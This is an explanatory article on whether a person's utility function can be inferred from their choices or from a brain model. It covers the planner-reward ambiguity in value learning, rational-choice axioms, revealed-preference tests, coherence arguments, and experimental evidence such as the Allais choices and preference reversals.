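# Inferring a Human Utility Function from Behaviour or from a Model of the Brain

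## What it means to infer a person's utility function

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to explain what people buy, decision theorists use them to say which choices are rational, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim at. Anyone who wants to know a particular person's utility function has to infer it from what the person does or, in principle, from a sufficiently detailed model of the person's brain.

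How promising it sounds to infer a person's utility function depends on what one takes a preference to be, and economists have changed their minds about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they once largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they treated utility as the amount of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only which option a person ranks higher. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preferences by choices alone, with no mention of mental states. Most economists did not follow him that far, and the dominant view today is again that a preference is a mental evaluation, which choices express. The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both the choice-based and the mental definition. He takes a preference to be a disposition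 that depends on the person's beliefs and can be produced by quite different mechanisms.

These positions differ on what counts as evidence of a person's preferences. On Samuelson's definition, a complete record of choices contains all there is to know about them, whereas on the psychological reading choices are only an effect of preferences, and the brain might contain further evidence. If Guala is right, studying the brain may help less than one would hope, because a preference need not correspond to any single kind of mechanism.

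Inferring a person's utility function means finding a mapping f such that f(X) = U, where X is information about the person and U is their utility function. The formula does not specify what X contains, what kind of object U is, or what would make the answer correct.

### What goes in

X could be any of four things, each richer than the one before:

- A behaviour log, which covers what the person has done so far and in which situations.
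- A complete policy, which covers what the person would do in every situation they could meet, including those they never will. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pictures it as a lookup table from every possible sequence of observations to an action, and gives the name "easy goal inference problem" to the task of finding what the person wants from such a table.
- An unlabelled brain emulation, meaning a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does, with no notes on what any part of it is for.
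- A labelled brain emulation, in which correct notes mark some parts as beliefs, others as preferences, and so on.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorts such inputs by level of access. Suppose the agent is a robot. An investigator with *black-box access* can put the robot in any surroundings and watch what it does, but cannot open it. *White-box access* adds the algorithm: the investigator can step through the source code line by line, except that somebody has replaced every variable name with a random string. *Structured white-box access* restores the names, and the names are right. A behaviour log amounts to partial black-box access. People have an odd mixture of levels with one another, since they see each other's behaviour from outside and also bring a ready-made theory of what goes on inside. (Someone who freezes on a stage is probably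 afraid.)

Anyone who has the code can run it to recover the behaviour, so going down the levels is easy. It is hard to go up because many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and one algorithm can be labelled in many ways. The top level also assumes that some part of the algorithm deserves the label "preference", which could be false. Preferences might instead be a summary that onlookers compute from many parts at once.

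### Policies, rewards and planners

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out this vocabulary in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, the world consists of states, and in each state the agent takes an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to another state.

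A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every state, such as going in at the doughnut shop or sitting down at the café. A *reward function*, R, is the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function. It gives a number to each state and action, and the agent's total reward is the sum of these numbers over time. For example, a walker might get minus 0.1 for every minute on foot and plus 5 for lunch. A *planner*, p, is the part of the agent that turns a reward function into a policy, with any biases and limits it has. A chess beginner and a grandmaster may both care only about winning and still play different moves because their planners differ.

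The three are related by p(R) = π. A pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. The investigator sees at most π and wants R, but has to solve for p as well.

The usual shortcut is to assume a particular planner. A *noisily rational* agent, also known as Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value: P(a) ∝ exp(α × value of a). At α = 0 the agent acts at random, and as α grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. For any α above 0, the agent makes a mistake less often the more value it would lose by it. With α = 1, for example, an agent facing two options picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time if it is worth one unit more, and about 95 per cent of the time if it is worth three units more.

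Another idea is to assume no particular planner and look for the simplest decomposition. *Kolmogorov complexity* measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The measure depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the results differ by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large.

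### Doughnuts on the way to the café

An example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows why the planner matters. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she reaches the shop, she goes in and eats there instead. An observer has to infer from this what she wants for lunch.

Here are three utility functions that fit. The numbers are invented, with no lunch at all set to zero in each case.

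| Café | Doughnuts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Temptation: near rewards loom too large |
| 6 | 10 | False belief: she thought the shop was closed |
| 10 | 9 | A slip: she chooses with some randomness |

The first account is temptation, which Evans and colleagues model with *hyperbolic discounting*. In its simplest form, this divides the value of an outcome by one plus its delay. If the shop is three steps from Alice's home and the café four, then at home the doughnuts look worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door the doughnuts have no delay and look worth 6, while the café, one step further on, looks worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. On the second account she makes no error of choice. She wanted doughnuts from the start, believed she could not have them, and changed her plan when she saw the shop's lights on. On the third account she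 is noisily rational with α = 1 and would buy the doughnuts on about 27 per cent of such walks.

A helpful friend would act differently in each case. Suppose a detour avoids the shop but takes Alice two units of effort. If temptation is the problem, the detour is worth taking, since she ends up with 8 units instead of 6. If she slipped, the detour isn't worth taking, because she loses only about a quarter of a unit on average from the slip. If she had a false belief, steering her away from the shop deprives her of what she wanted most.

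More observation would narrow down the possible explanations. The slip becomes a poor explanation if she buys doughnuts every day, and so does the false belief if she keeps setting out for the café after learning the shop's opening hours. But records of her behaviour don't show which actions were mistakes, so the investigator eventually has to assume something about what counts as a mistake or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption* because observations alone cannot supply it.

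People often bring in such premises. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of walks like Alice's, and the top-rated explanation for hers was that she gave in to temptation. But the participants were helped by knowing that she had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, which rules out the second row, and by having seen two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café better.

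### What comes out

The easiest output to infer is a *ranking*, in this case café over doughnuts over no lunch. The first and third rows of the table give the same ranking but different answers about the detour, so a ranking is not enough for anyone who has to weigh one gain against another.

A stronger output is a utility function *up to scale and zero point*. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one temperature gap is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Similarly, doubling all of Alice's utilities or adding seven to each doesn't change what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity unproblematic, and "a unique utility function" normally means one that is unique up to scale and zero point.

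The output could also be a *set of utility functions*, either because the investigator lacks the data to choose between candidates, as with Alice, or because the person has no settled preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Only the first kind leaves a single function to find, because the person would settle it in exactly one way after reflecting or learning more. The second kind could be settled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The third kind is never settled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

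A utility function also needs a *domain*, the set of things it assigns numbers to. Economists often use bundles of goods, but as the encyclopedia entry notes, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to heat a room or build a shelter. The main alternatives are experiences, states of the world, and whole histories. A function over experiences cannot distinguish having loyal friends from being completely fooled into thinking so. A function over world states can, but it doesn't account for how a state came about, so a fortune won by fraud scores the same as one earned honestly. A function over whole histories captures both differences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the output of Armstrong's proposed procedure as a utility function over whole histories.

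Richer domains can make a utility function less informative. In some of the explanations that Evans and colleagues tested, Alice buys doughnuts because she wants variety after two lunches at the café. If "doughnuts after two café lunches" counts as a separate outcome with its own utility, then buying them need not be an error. With enough distinctions of this sort, a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, and it then gives no guidance about what the person wants.

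### Four senses of "well defined"

Whether a person's utility function is well defined is really four questions.

The mapping must return an output for every input it accepts. The encyclopedia entry gives the hard case of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of numbers to the three stamps can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be greater than itself.

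*Is the output unique?* Alice's lunch fails here, with three candidates that differ by more than scale and zero point.

In the mathematician's sense, an inference method f is well-defined only if its output does not depend on how one describes the agent. "Take the numerator" is not a well-defined operation on numbers, because 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number but have different numerators. Likewise, two programmers might emulate the same brain in different languages, or divide it into modules differently. If f returns different utility functions for the two emulations, its output partly reflects the programmers' habits. This worry applies directly to methods that rely on Kolmogorov complexity.

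One test of an inferred utility function is whether the person would accept it as their own. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A utility function that ranks smoking highest might predict every cigarette, but the smoker would still reject it. The test is unreliable, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing only the order of the questions altered how people assessed their own values.

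A mapping can pass the first three tests and still be worthless. For example, if f assigns every person the utility function that gives every outcome zero, then an output always exists, it is unique, and redescribing the brain does not change it. The difficulty is in passing all four tests at once.

There may be nothing that has all four. Christiano thinks cognitive science might one day answer the inference problem, but considers the reply much more likely to be "Your question wasn't well defined." *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes several assumptions, including that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences that a utility or reward function can represent. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. If so, U must at least be tied to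 a particular time, and asking people about their preferences may change those preferences.

### Why AI researchers want the goal

Much of the time, a system doesn't need a utility function. If it copies what a competent person does, it will be about as useful as that person. It needs a utility function when it is supposed to do better. Christiano observes that even a perfectly accurate model of a human only gets as far as mimicry. For example, an assistant that imitates Alice buys the doughnuts, whichever row of the table is true. To improve on her, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and the split into planner and reward function provides this. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward function carries over to new environments better than a policy does, is easier to interpret, and is usually much shorter to write down.

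The resulting difficulty, as Daniel Filan put it to the researcher Rohin Shah on his podcast AXRP (2020), is that finding out what people are trying to do requires finding out how they are trying to do it. Shah agreed. The obvious plan is to infer the person's mistakes and utility function together, then have the machine maximise only the utility function. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that this cannot work without additional assumptions. It also argues against settling for imitation, because if the safe methods only match human performance, economic incentives will push people towards unsafe methods that exceed it.

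Developers mostly avoid the problem. They train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual aim as better performance on specific skills rather than a measured fit to specific values. That may be enough for narrow tasks. Christiano grants that people driving from one place to another behave rationally enough for a simple model of error to work. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond one simple domain and it is far less clear what a person who made no mistakes would do.

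## Choices that satisfy the axioms of rational choice

Inferring a utility function would be much easier if people never made mistakes. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent in four ways has a utility function, unique up to scale and zero point. Their theorem uses the agent's preferences between *lotteries*, each of which yields outcomes with known probabilities. It needs something closer to a complete policy than a behaviour log, which reveals few of these preferences because nobody faces more than a handful of the possible lotteries.

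### Preferences between lotteries

The four axioms are:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
- *Continuity.* If L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* If L is better than M, then a gamble that yields L with some probability and N otherwise is better than the same gamble with M in place of L.

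An agent that satisfies all four axioms always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that an agent that violates any of the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

We can work out the numbers from Alice's choices about lunch. She likes the café best and no lunch least, so let the café be worth 1 and no lunch 0. Suppose she can have either doughnuts for certain or a ticket that gives her the café with probability p and no lunch otherwise. She takes the ticket if p is close to 1 and the doughnuts if p is close to 0, and by continuity there is a p in between at which she doesn't mind which she gets. If that p is 0.6, the doughnuts must be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. By independence, we can replace doughnuts with this ticket in any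 lottery, and she will like the new lottery exactly as much as the old one. For example, a coin toss between doughnuts and no lunch is as good to her as a 30 per cent chance of the café. Every lottery over the three outcomes is equivalent in this way to some chance of the café, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Had we given the café 25 and no lunch 5, the doughnuts would have come out at 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17. The new numbers are 20 times the old ones plus 5, a change of scale and zero point that mathematicians call a *positive affine transformation*. Nothing else is free. Once we have chosen numbers for the best and the worst outcome, Alice's answer settles the third. (Step-by-step reward functions allow some further changes, known as reward shaping.)

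Questions about lotteries can therefore distinguish between explanations that a ranking cannot. If Alice slipped, the doughnuts were worth 9 and the café 10, and a careful Alice would be indifferent at 0.9 instead of 0.6. But the method fails if she suffers from temptation. At home, the delayed doughnuts look worth 1.5 and the delayed café 2, so she is indifferent at 0.75. At the shop door, the doughnuts look worth 6 and the café 5, so she ranks the doughnuts higher, and the same method values them at 1.2 times the café. She satisfies all four axioms at each moment, and the theorem gives two utility functions, neither of which is the one we gave her.

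### Purchases

Economists can rarely ask people about lotteries, but they have many records of what people buy and at what prices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved what economists can infer from a finite list of these records. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the work that followed in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

Someone who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more reveals that the first is at least as good to them. If the other was strictly cheaper, the first must be strictly better, since they could have bought the other and had money left for a little more of everything. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict comparison. Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing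 utility function makes every purchase the best that the person could afford. The function must be strictly increasing for this to be a real test because, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a function that gives every basket the same utility fits any data.

The proof also provides a recipe. For each purchase t, look for a number u<sub>t</sub>, the utility of the basket bought, and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub>, roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

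u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

A computer can find such numbers quickly or show that none exist. The utility of any other basket x is then the smallest value of the right-hand side over all t, with x in place of s.

The recipe finds a utility function, but rarely the only one. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears 2, and a shopper spends 10 on six apples and two pears. When the prices swap, she buys two apples and six pears, again for 10. On each day the other day's basket would have cost 14, more than she spent, so her choices are consistent but don't determine which basket she prefers. With both λs set to 1, the second basket's utility can be anything from 4 below the first's to 4 above it.

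A second shopper buys five pears for 10 when apples cost 1 and pears 2. After the prices swap, he buys five apples for 10. Both times he could have bought the other basket for 5, so he has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other. No strictly increasing utility function fits his choices.

Afriat later proposed a measure of how badly such data fail. The *critical cost efficiency index* counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the second shopper, any e above 0.5 implies that each basket is strictly better than the other. At exactly 0.5, the limit is 5, which is what the rejected basket cost, so the comparisons imply only that the two baskets are equally good. His index is therefore 0.5, while a consistent shopper's is 1.

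Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the shortfall as wasted money, meaning that the person spends more than they need to reach their level of utility. For example, if the second shopper cares only about the number of pieces of fruit, he could have bought five pieces of the cheaper kind for 5 each day, so he wasted half his money.

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares Afriat's index with several other measures of inconsistency. One measures how much of what the person could have bought they would have preferred to what they chose, and another measures the distance from the observed data to the nearest consistent data. The purchase data don't determine which departures from consistency count as large mistakes, so an analyst who wants the utility function that best fits an inconsistent shopper has to decide this when choosing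 a measure.

### Beliefs and utilities together

Outside casinos, people rarely know the probabilities they face. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. If she stays in her home town, her life stays the same. If she moves, she lives on the boat, which storms may or may not damage. An observer who sees her stay doesn't know whether she dislikes living on boats or doubts that this one is seaworthy.

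In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer both beliefs and utilities from choices between *acts*, whose outcomes depend on the *state* of the world. If the woman chooses a bet that pays £100 if the boat is seaworthy over one that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, she must think the boat is more likely than not to be seaworthy. Comparisons with events of other probabilities narrow her belief down to a number. (Savage didn't assume that fair coins exist, but his axioms guarantee events that can be used in the same way.) Once her probabilities are known, acts can be treated as lotteries, and her utilities can be inferred as Alice's were. If her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, they yield exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

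This uniqueness depends on the assumption that £100 is worth the same to her whether or not the boat is seaworthy. Suppose she is indifferent between receiving £100 if the boat is seaworthy and £100 if it isn't. Savage's method then assigns each state a probability of one half. But she might be 80 per cent confident in the boat and value money four times as much if she has repairs to pay for, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. In general, we can infer from choices only the product of a state's probability and the utility of an outcome in that state. If we multiply the probability by some number and divide the utility by the same number, the predicted choices don't change.

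The method is hard to repair by describing the outcomes more fully, as "£100 and a leaking boat" and "£100 and a sound boat", because Savage's theorem also requires preferences about acts that yield the same outcome in every state, and nobody can have a leaking boat in the state where the boat is sound. The economist Edi Karni and others have developed theories of *state-dependent utility*, which drop the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state but need further evidence to separate beliefs from utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people with such utilities, and that we are arguably such people.

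### Preferences with gaps

Someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda may violate the completeness axiom. This differs from indifference, because someone who considered the two losses exactly equal would choose to save the pyramids if one extra monument could be saved with them, while someone who cannot compare the losses may remain undecided.

For Alice, dropping completeness turns the indifference point into a range. She might prefer doughnuts to any ticket with less than a 60 per cent chance of the café, prefer the ticket above 90 per cent, and have no preference in between. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still agree with every preference of an agent with incomplete preferences, although it also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility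 functions can represent the gaps as well. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as much expected utility as M. Alice's set could contain one function that values doughnuts at 0.6 and another that values them at 0.9. Adding a third that values them at 0.75 would not change the preferences represented, because it agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other.

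Such gaps are hard to detect from behaviour, because Alice has to choose something to eat even when she has no preference. On Monday she may take doughnuts over a 75 per cent ticket, and on Tuesday a 70 per cent ticket over doughnuts, without making a mistake on either day. An observer who assumes completeness would see a contradiction, since a 75 per cent ticket is better than a 70 per cent one. Samuelson's definition of preferences by choices rules out the explanation that she had no preference, unless the observer adds a rule about which choices to count.

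### When any behaviour maximises something

The shopper who always bought the more expensive fruit looked wasteful because we assumed that five pears are the same outcome on both days. Perhaps he was buying presents, and expensive fruit makes a better present. Then "five pears when pears are expensive" and "five pears when pears are cheap" are different outcomes, and his purchases are no longer inconsistent.

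The philosopher John Broome discusses a traveller called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home is restful when he could have gone to Rome, but cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. Treating these as two different outcomes removes the circle. If such splits are always allowed, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

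In a 2018 debate about advanced AI, Rohin Shah argued that every agent, even a robot that only twitches, maximises expected utility for some utility function. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that a sufficiently capable agent will look as if it maximises expected utility, because an agent that violates the axioms accepts losses it could have avoided. For example, a stamp collector with circular preferences will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the stamp he started with. Shah showed that for any policy, one can define a utility function over histories that awards 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores a point at every step, and no other policy scores as many.

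*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the point for observed behaviour that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

Consistency axioms compare choices that have outcomes in common. Someone who chooses X over Y today and Y over X tomorrow is inconsistent only if X and Y are the same things on both days. When outcomes are whole histories, no outcome occurs twice. A person's answers to questions about lotteries over entire lives could still violate the independence axiom, but no record of actual behaviour contains such answers.

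Shah's function exists for every policy, but it is useless for inferring what someone wants because it adds no information to the policy and counts every action the policy takes as correct.

The usual response is to restrict what utility may depend on. Economists who apply GARP assume that it depends only on the quantities of goods and rises with them, which is why the second shopper could fail their test. But a restriction can also exclude too much: letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment rules out Shah's construction, but also anyone's preference for an honest fortune over a stolen one.

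Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might count as such a difference, while the colour of the price tag presumably would not. The axioms then rule out some patterns of choice again, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that judgement a normative assumption, and it has to be made before the theorem is applied.

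Another argument starts from how agents come about. Evolution and machine training both favour results, and an animal that spends its energy going round in circles leaves fewer descendants. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah's conclusion for the reason given in her title, although she accepts that any apparent cycle, such as a trip to Paris and back, can be excused by describing the agent's wants finely enough. Such arguments give empirical grounds for thinking that Shah's functions describe animals and trained machines poorly, but they are much less helpful with the details of one person's values. People care about honesty, courage and presents, and we can't learn from natural selection whether this particular shopper was generous or careless. We could ask him, but his answer would be evidence about his state of mind that his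 purchases don't provide.

### A summary of choices or a quantity in the head

If a person satisfies the axioms, on a sensible description of the outcomes, the theorems imply that we *can* represent her as maximising expected utility. They don't imply that anything in her head corresponds to the numbers in that representation. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make the machine a human teller.

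Meacham and Weisberg's main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Someone might object that no mind could work like this, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that the objection relies on a psychological law connecting desire with choice, which the theorem does not contain.

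The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in 2000 by showing that the same choices can fit a different kind of psychology. For instance, let strength of belief run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that b = 9p + 1, and let the agent maximise the sum of (b − 1) × u. This sum is nine times expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices as before, although its degrees of belief are no longer probabilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two such representations describe different minds and when they differ only in notation. In this example the difference seems to be one of notation, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, a realist about utility is committed only to whatever structure the equivalent representations share, not to the particular numbers.

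The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the derived functions need not match a person's actual beliefs and desires, but reply on behalf of realism that such a match would best explain why the person's choices satisfy the axioms. This is a reasonable bet for an agent whose choices do satisfy them. It has less support for actual people, whose choices violate the axioms in ways that psychologists have documented. Meacham and Weisberg point to other theories that predict those choices better. They also find no evidence that the functions describe what people *would* believe and want if they were consistent, since there are many ways to become consistent.

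"Utility" can be defined as whatever number the theorem produces. Meacham and Weisberg object that on this definition most people have no utilities, because they violate the axioms, and that the advice to maximise expected utility becomes empty, because anyone who has utilities already follows it. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* proposes instead to take probabilities and utilities as the basic notions and to justify a rule for choosing from them. This approach requires learning the utilities from something other than the theorem.

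If utility is a quantity in the brain, the utility function that the theorem derives from a person's choices is only a hypothesis about how that person's brain works, and anyone with an emulation of the brain could refute it by examining the emulation. In Holmes's case, the utilities inferred from his choices would be his old ones, but an investigator who knew how to read his brain would find Moriarty's.

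## Human choices in the laboratory

The theorems give a utility function only for people whose choices satisfy the axioms. Economists and psychologists have tested whether ordinary people's choices do since the 1950s, and many of their results count against a single stable function. Some of those results have weakened under closer study.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that fits no utility function. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a version of these choices to 72 people for their paper *Prospect Theory* (1979). The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then lived on about 3,000 pounds a month.

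- *Choice 1.* Either 2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- *Choice 2.* Either a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and otherwise nothing.

In choice 1, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400, and in choice 2, 83 per cent chose the 2,500. Most people (61 per cent) did both.

Suppose one of them maximises expected utility, and let nothing be worth 0. Choice 1 then implies

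u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). But choice 2 implies 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400), which is the same inequality the other way round. The axiom at fault is independence. Both options in choice 1 contain a 66 per cent chance of 2,400, and choice 2 replaces it in both with a 66 per cent chance of nothing, which should make no difference.

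Leonard Savage, whose theorem relies on a version of this axiom, made the inconsistent choices when he first met Allais's problem. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, saw that the two choices differed only in tickets that paid the same whichever option he took, and decided that one of his answers was a mistake. Other people stand by both answers. They say that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a guaranteed 2,400. If that counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, the contradiction disappears. A behaviour log doesn't show whether a person would consider one of their choices a mistake, as Savage did, or stand by both.

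The effect is also less general than its fame suggests. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko (2022) collected 81 experiments and found that the effect tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the prizes are imaginary and the middle prize, 2,400, is very close to the top prize, 2,500.

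### Preference reversals

Kahneman and Tversky accounted for the Allais choices by replacing expected utility with a more flexible formula. No such formula helps if a person's ranking of two options depends on how they are asked for it.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The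 opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet but sometimes slips, either when choosing or when naming a price. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, p × (1 − p) would have to be about 0.295 to match the observed frequencies, but it can't be more than 0.25.

Because the students in that experiment knew their decisions were imaginary, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 students, a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and was reminded of the earlier answers before the last round. Six of them still reversed their preference every time they had picked the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

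In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one follow-up interview, the student had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 all three times. But his final prices were 400 for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone could therefore sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and hold no bet, and the same trades could be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the points they could lose in this way. Two refused to change their answers, insisting that they reflected how they felt about the bets.

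Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the students used different procedures for the two tasks. To name a price, they started from the amount they could win and adjusted it downwards, but not by enough, which inflated the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people bid higher for the long shot, but the size of the prize hardly affected which bet they chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that utilities inferred from either task are suspect.

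Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to show that preference reversal was an artefact. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes its experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite stronger incentives and tighter controls. Collins and James (2015) note that in 1996 James Cox and Grether made them less common by using repeated rounds of a market.

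Results like this led Plott to propose the *discovered preference hypothesis*, that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. If he is right, their first answers in an unfamiliar task are poor evidence, and the investigator should discard early choices and keep practised ones. But a market may also influence people's answers. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the prices the bidders had just seen. People also get much less practice at choosing a career than at buying groceries.

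The most informative test of reversals compares the two procedures within the same person. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, offered 184 participants a safe bet with an 80 per cent chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25 per cent chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and each of various certain sums four times. The sum at which someone took the bet about half the time gives its value without asking them to name a price. Participants also stated a value for each bet directly, using a slider that always started at zero.

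| | Inferred from repeated choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People who did the opposite | 1 | 1 |

Preference reversals almost disappear when both rankings come from choices. When people instead stated how much each bet was worth to them, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times.

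Each method gives fairly consistent results. People who stated a high value for one long shot tended to do so for another (a rank correlation of 0.915), but stated and inferred values of the same long shot had a correlation of only 0.165. The long shot's average payoff is £12.50, so these people appear risk-averse in their choices but risk-seeking in their stated values. An economist could fit a plausible utility function to either set of answers. Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on which set reveals the true preferences.

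### Anchored prices and swapped photographs

Consistent answers need not come from stable preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a less useful trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number shifted the general level of the prices but left their order sensible, so the order alone would not reveal its influence.

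*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people could value the same experience positively or negatively depending on the question they were asked. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. The first group then offered money to attend, while the second demanded payment.

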